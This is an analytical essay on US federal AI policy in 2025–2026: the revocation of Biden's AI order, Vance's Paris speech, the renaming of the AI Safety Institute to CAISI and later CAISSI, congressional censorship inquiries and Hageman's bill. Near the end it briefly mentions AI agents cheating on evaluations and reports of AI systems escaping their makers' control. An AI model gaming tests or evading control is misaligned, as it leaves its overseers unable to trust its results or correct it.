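On January 20, Trump signed the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or EO 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110. The AI order was 59th in a list of 78 items that also included orders on ethics rules, electric cars and vaccination. Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". He gave no reason specific to AI. His criticism of diversity programmes comes closest, because EO 14110 had relied on an earlier Biden order on racial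 equity, which Trump revoked in the same list.

On the same day, Trump signed EO 14149, the White House's *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it he said officials had censored Americans by putting "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies "under the guise" of fighting misinformation. He banned the use of federal money for unconstitutional censorship and told the attorney general to investigate the previous four years. According to WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.' What does that mean?*, experts worried that the administration would use the order to punish civil servants and misinformation researchers. The order's account is very close to the subcommittee's, but the order doesn't mention AI.

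EO 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on January 23. In it, Trump treated Biden's order as already revoked and told officials to find and undo anything done under it that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". He also called for an action plan within 180 days. He said his policy was meant to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order doesn't mention censorship, and it uses the word "safe" only when giving the title of Biden's order.

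The White House has been inconsistent about which order revoked Biden's. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House (White House, 2025), Trump wrote that EO 14148 had revoked it. That December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he said that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" under EO 14179. The texts of the orders support the letter. The later version is still useful because it gives a business motive for the revocation, while the original list gave no motive.

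None of the three January orders cites the subcommittee, but that is only weak evidence against its influence, because presidents seldom credit a congressional committee in an executive order. Stronger evidence is that Trump dealt with AI and censorship in separate documents when he could easily have combined them. If the subcommittee's staff had persuaded the White House that safety policy was a form of censorship, EO 14149 would have been the obvious place to say so.

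The orders also don't explain why the government should stop collecting reports on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The objection to "engineered social agendas" applies to a few phrases in EO 14110 and perhaps to its civil rights section, and Trump could have deleted those and kept the rest. The claim that the order blocked innovation does apply to the reporting requirement, but Trump didn't estimate what the reports cost. The cost was probably small for companies that could afford to train models of that size.

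### Vance's speech

JD Vance explained the new policy at greater length on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in his first speech abroad as vice president. Britain had held the first of these meetings in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He was joining a change that others had begun. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the title, and an NPR host, introducing a report by correspondent Shivaram (2025), said that the summit was becoming "less and less about safety".

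Vance then listed four priorities, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States the partner other countries prefer. It would avoid "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry as it was taking off. It would keep AI free from ideological bias and stop American AI from becoming "a tool for authoritarian censorship". And it would follow a "pro-worker growth path", because he believed AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

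Vance's argument about safety was mostly economic. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety regulation, because such rules may protect them from competitors. This doesn't settle whether a rule is good, since a company can profit from a regulation that also protects the public.

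Vance criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, for "policing so-called misinformation". He did not name the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI models. Like the subcommittee, he used a dispute about social media to explain what he feared from AI. But he separated safety from censorship, saying that it was one thing to protect a child from an online predator and "something quite different" to keep adults from accessing an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

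Vance came closest to connecting the two subjects in a passage about big companies. He warned against a future in which "massive players" dominate AI and use it "to censor or control users' thoughts", then said that the loudest demands for regulation often came from companies that already led the market. He didn't say that safety rules help censors, though a listener could conclude it. His account also differs from the subcommittee's December report. The staff had described AI companies as giving in to government pressure, whereas Vance thought that the companies themselves might be the censors and that they were trying to use the government. His version is closer to Lukianoff's at the February 2024 hearing.

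Vance then recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as Black, an apparent reference to the Gemini episode, and promised that the administration "will ensure" that American AI is free from ideological bias. This promise is hard to reconcile with the subcommittee's first recommendation, that the government stay out of companies' decisions about bias in their models. Someone in government would have to decide what counts as bias, which creates the same gatekeeper problem whichever party's idea of neutrality the government prefers.

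Vance acknowledged some dangers from AI. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to keep them from getting capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". He never said which concerns should stay, and he didn't mention biological weapons or loss of human control, two of the dangers that EO 14110 had singled out.

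In his Paris speech, Vance opposed censorship and making safety the main aim of AI policy, but he didn't equate safety with censorship. He presented safety as a distraction, and sometimes as a trick by large companies. The subcommittee's staff had made the more serious charge that government safety policy was itself a way to control speech.

### How others heard the speech

Some listeners linked AI safety and censorship more closely than Vance had. Deseret News (2025) took his phrase "authoritarian censorship" to mean content moderation. His remarks about the Digital Services Act make that reading possible, but elsewhere in the speech he used "authoritarian" only for hostile foreign governments. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting Europe's "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation, a phrase that makes caution and limits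 on speech sound like parts of one policy.

R Street focused mainly on competition. It said that layers of regulation had left Europe without leading technology companies, and that if Western firms fell behind, China and other autocratic states would gain more influence over technology and over what people can say. This argument links AI regulation to free speech more persuasively than the subcommittee's did, because it doesn't require believing that safety testers are secret censors. But it depends on how much a particular rule slows companies down, and a duty to report test results would slow them much less than a licensing system.

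The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, liked the speech for economic reasons. Its policy director Richards (2025) called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, also interpreted the speech as an argument for putting innovation ahead of regulation and international agreements.

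In Europe, the speech came across as an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a growing three-way rift over the future of AI, a technology that critics warned could either secure human progress for generations or "set the stage for its downfall". The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement.

People who worry about AI safety could object to the speech without relying on European law. Vance had asked his audience to choose between safety and opportunity, but a developer can test whether a model helps with weapons and still release it. Testing delays the public's access only a little unless it finds something serious, in which case the delay is worthwhile. Vance could reasonably have answered that governments rarely stop at such tests, but in Paris he spoke as if the tests themselves were the problem.

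## The renamed AI Safety Institute and Republican policy since

The subcommittee lapsed in January 2025, but Jordan still chaired the full House Judiciary Committee and continued the inquiry into AI. On March 13, a month after Vance's speech in Paris, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies asking for information on what the committee called "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure". He wanted the kind of evidence his staff's December report had lacked.

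### Jordan's letters to AI companies

The sixteen companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, as well as Adobe and the chipmaker Nvidia, which don't run speech platforms. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, Jordan wanted five years of records on the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs or outputs. He asked for the companies' messages to officials and their internal discussions of those messages. He was mainly interested in "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", terms his staff had picked out in December.

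Engadget called the requests subpoenas, which companies have to obey. But the House Judiciary Committee's official list, *Letters*, shows them as ordinary letters and marks other requests as subpoenas, so the companies were probably free to refuse.

Private records are the best way to find out whether companies accepted the White House's voluntary commitments out of fear, so the request was reasonable. But Jordan made it three months after his staff had announced their conclusion. The committee's list, which runs to July 2026, includes no second round of letters on the subject. Jordan did subpoena ten technology companies in March 2026, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, but the list doesn't include the reason. Much of his other work on censorship concerned foreign governments. He had subpoenaed eight companies about foreign censorship in February 2025, and he later wrote to an Australian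 regulator about the censorship of American speech.

### New wording for NIST's research partners

NIST also changed its partnership agreement with the outside scientists who worked with the AI Safety Institute. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, an early 2025 Wired story reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

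Trump's January order on AI is a more direct source for this wording than the subcommittee's argument, which it also seems to reflect. The order had called for systems free from ideological bias and listed human flourishing and economic competitiveness among its aims. A NIST official who wanted to comply with the president could have copied the wording from the order without drawing on the subcommittee's argument.

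The agreement also no longer mentioned tools for authenticating content, tracing its origin or labelling it as synthetic. NIST was giving up useful work on fraud along with the work that conservatives distrusted. Labelling a video as AI-made doesn't remove it or judge the opinion in it, though someone who sees misinformation research as censorship would welcome the omission.

Deleting "AI safety" was stranger than deleting "fairness." Fairness involves contested political judgments, but AI safety also includes testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which the institute continued to do.

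### The renaming in June 2025

The institute had an uncertain few months. The administration left it out of the delegation to Paris, and it narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not seem hostile to it. He had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, Fortune (2025) reported.

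On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives his reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

Lutnick's statement came closer to the subcommittee's charge than Trump's January orders or Vance's speech had. Trump had accused officials of censoring people under the guise of fighting misinformation. Lutnick made the same accusation against the government's AI testers, with national security as the guise, and gave no example. "Regulations" could plausibly refer to the reporting duty under Biden's order, but "censorship" has no plausible referent, because nobody had shown that the institute had asked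 a company to suppress an opinion.

In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The contradiction is plainer in the department's list of duties, which still includes most of the old institute's testing work.

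| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside NIST |
| Tests of American models | Under voluntary agreements with developers | Under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Dangers named | "Safety risks" in the company agreements; national security in its taskforce | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
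| Foreign models | Not part of the company agreements | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Work abroad | Chaired a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Synthetic content | Took part in funding research through the network | Not listed |

The biggest changes are in foreign policy. The old institute had worked with other countries on common methods, while CAISI was supposed to defend American companies against those countries' rules and compare American AI with that of America's rivals. These changes resemble the subcommittee's recommendation against working with foreign governments on AI rules that lead to censorship, but they also follow from Trump's ordinary trade policy.

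Much less changed for U.S. developers. CAISI became industry's main government contact for testing, which is a friendlier description of the job, but the old institute had courted industry too. When it signed its first agreements, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in NIST's announcement that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

"Demonstrable" may be the most important new word. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by giving it software to examine. It is much harder to demonstrate that people could lose control of a future system. Biden's order had named that danger, but Lutnick's list leaves it out. The list begins with "such as", so CAISI could still study loss of control, but its staff would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable.

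MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. MacKenzie's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and had a reason to sound positive, but the center's duties mostly support the claim of continuity.

Two other facts count against the idea that the administration renamed the institute because it had accepted the subcommittee's theory. Five days before the announcement, Axios reported that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. If the report was right, officials were still willing to keep the word "safety" days before the announcement, which would be odd if they thought it was code for censorship. Britain had also already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute,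 days after the Paris summit, and said it would stop working on bias and AI-made disinformation, according to Fortune. The Labour government had no reason to follow Jim Jordan, but it may have wanted to please Washington, or decided that a testing body does better without arguments about opinion.

### The action plan and the "woke AI" order

In July 2025 Trump released his AI Action Plan and signed an order against "woke AI". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American AI. The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The subcommittee's staff had criticised the framework's companion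 document.

That addressed the most valid part of the staff's complaint, since it stopped a federal agency from advising companies on contested opinions. The plan treated testing models for weapons risks as a separate matter. It called for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The second task requires government testers to judge political content, although the target is a foreign state's propaganda.

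The order on "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gave DEI as the main example of an ideology that distorts models. According to Hageman's office, the order found that models were already suppressing accurate history to advance "DEI narratives". The best-known example is the 2024 Gemini episode.

One objection is that this order is itself government pressure on AI output. A developer that wants federal contracts has to convince officials that its model is neutral, and those officials serve a president with strong views on what neutral means. A rule about what the government buys can change the answers everyone gets, as could Biden's advice on the government's own chatbots.

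In the order itself, the administration answered that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This answer is good as far as it goes, because a government has to choose some product and is entitled to want a chatbot that is accurate about George Washington. A company that disagrees can decline the contract and sell to other customers.

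But the subcommittee's staff had rejected that kind of defence when they called Biden's commitments voluntary in name only. Losing a federal contract is a more definite penalty than the ones they suspected. Anyone who accepted the staff's reasoning in December 2024 should have been alarmed by the order seven months later, unless the real complaint was about which opinions the government favoured. A narrower order would have been easier to defend. It could have required factual accuracy and made companies disclose how they had tuned their models, without naming one side's ideology as the problem.

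### Hageman's bill

The subcommittee's influence is easiest to see in Congress. On June 11, 2026, Harriet Hageman, a former member of the subcommittee, introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let Americans sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights. Her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) cites the subcommittee's December 2024 report by name as part of the case for the bill. This is direct evidence that the report influenced later Republican policy, though Hageman was citing her own panel and had already raised the issue in February 2024, ten months before the report came out.

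Eighteen months after the report, Hageman's office presented the staff's allegation as an established fact. It wrote that the report "found" the Biden administration to be "coercing developers to suppress content", but the staff hadn't produced a case of this.

The bill's other authority was Trump's National Policy Framework for AI of March 2026. According to Hageman's office, Trump asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give people a way to seek redress when agencies censor what they express on AI platforms. The White House adopted something very close to the staff's first recommendation. Its emphasis had also changed since the previous December, when Trump opened an order on a national AI framework with the White House's usual themes of security and "dominance".

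Under the bill, a federal employee could not "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to do any of four things:

- suppress or alter a model's outputs because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief;
- change its training data, weights or settings to filter expression by viewpoint;
- deny or degrade a user's access because of the user's views or party;
- collect or disclose a user's prompts in order to watch or punish lawful expression.

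This is much better than the December report because it separates opinions from dangerous abilities. Telling a developer that its model explains how to culture anthrax isn't objecting to a viewpoint. Going by this summary, CAISI could keep testing for weapons and hacking, and a court could tell whether it had gone beyond that.

The weak point is the verb "encourage", because Hageman's proposal would let people sue individual employees over some lawful persuasion. A health official who asks a developer why its chatbot recommends a useless cancer treatment might wonder whether a judge would call the recommendation a viewpoint. Many officials would keep quiet, including some with useful warnings.

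The bill is also hard to reconcile with the order on "woke AI", which Hageman's office cites in support of the bill. A procurement officer who tells a company to remove DEI from its model's answers is inducing an AI provider to alter outputs because of ideology. Congress could exempt purchasing, but the bill would then allow the form of pressure that the government now uses most openly.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

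In late May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, renaming it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop reported that the consortium would keep some of its previous work but change its scope. According to The National (2026), NIST said the group would focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and that the change would help carry out Trump's action plan. NIST didn't repeat Lutnick's charge of censorship in that explanation.

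CAISI's stated priorities had moved in the same direction. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, mainly concerned with promoting American AI and with security: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

Yet CAISI was testing more companies than its predecessor had. By early June 2026 it had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. The administration had condemned the old institute for censorship, but it was now expanding the testing that the subcommittee's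 staff had called gatekeeping.

The second name change came from an executive order and had nothing to do with safety or censorship. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old legal definition, and that existing laws and contracts keep their wording. NIST began updating its language, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters was using the new name by October 12.

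In late November, NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still listed the centre's June 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Whatever the centre calls it, its work is recognisably AI safety work. It still signs voluntary agreements and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has also assessed Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task.

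### The testers and the White House

CAISI was struggling by then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a small office with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

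Officials at the centre had also started to answer informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

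ABC News cites people who think the move could help the centre, because access to Trump could bring it prominence and perhaps money, both of which it needs. The critics worry that political staff could soften or bury its findings on hacking or bioweapons to please the technology industry. The subcommittee's staff had imagined the opposite problem, in which officials would use tests to control companies.

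Both dangers grow when testers work for the president's aides. Reuters describes CAISSI as part of the administration's framework for testing advanced AI before release. A White House that sees the results first and has publicly said which opinions it dislikes in a chatbot has more of the leverage that worried the subcommittee's staff than the AI Safety Institute ever had. There is no evidence that it has used CAISSI this way, but the staff raised their concerns about the old institute when there was no evidence against it either.

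Trump's own tone had become more cautious by then. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply, according to ABC News. The pact closely resembles the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023, which the subcommittee's staff had treated as disguised orders. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

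On December 4 Trump praised the term "super intelligence" but added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say "AI", although Trump has called people who don't use his term "the enemy".
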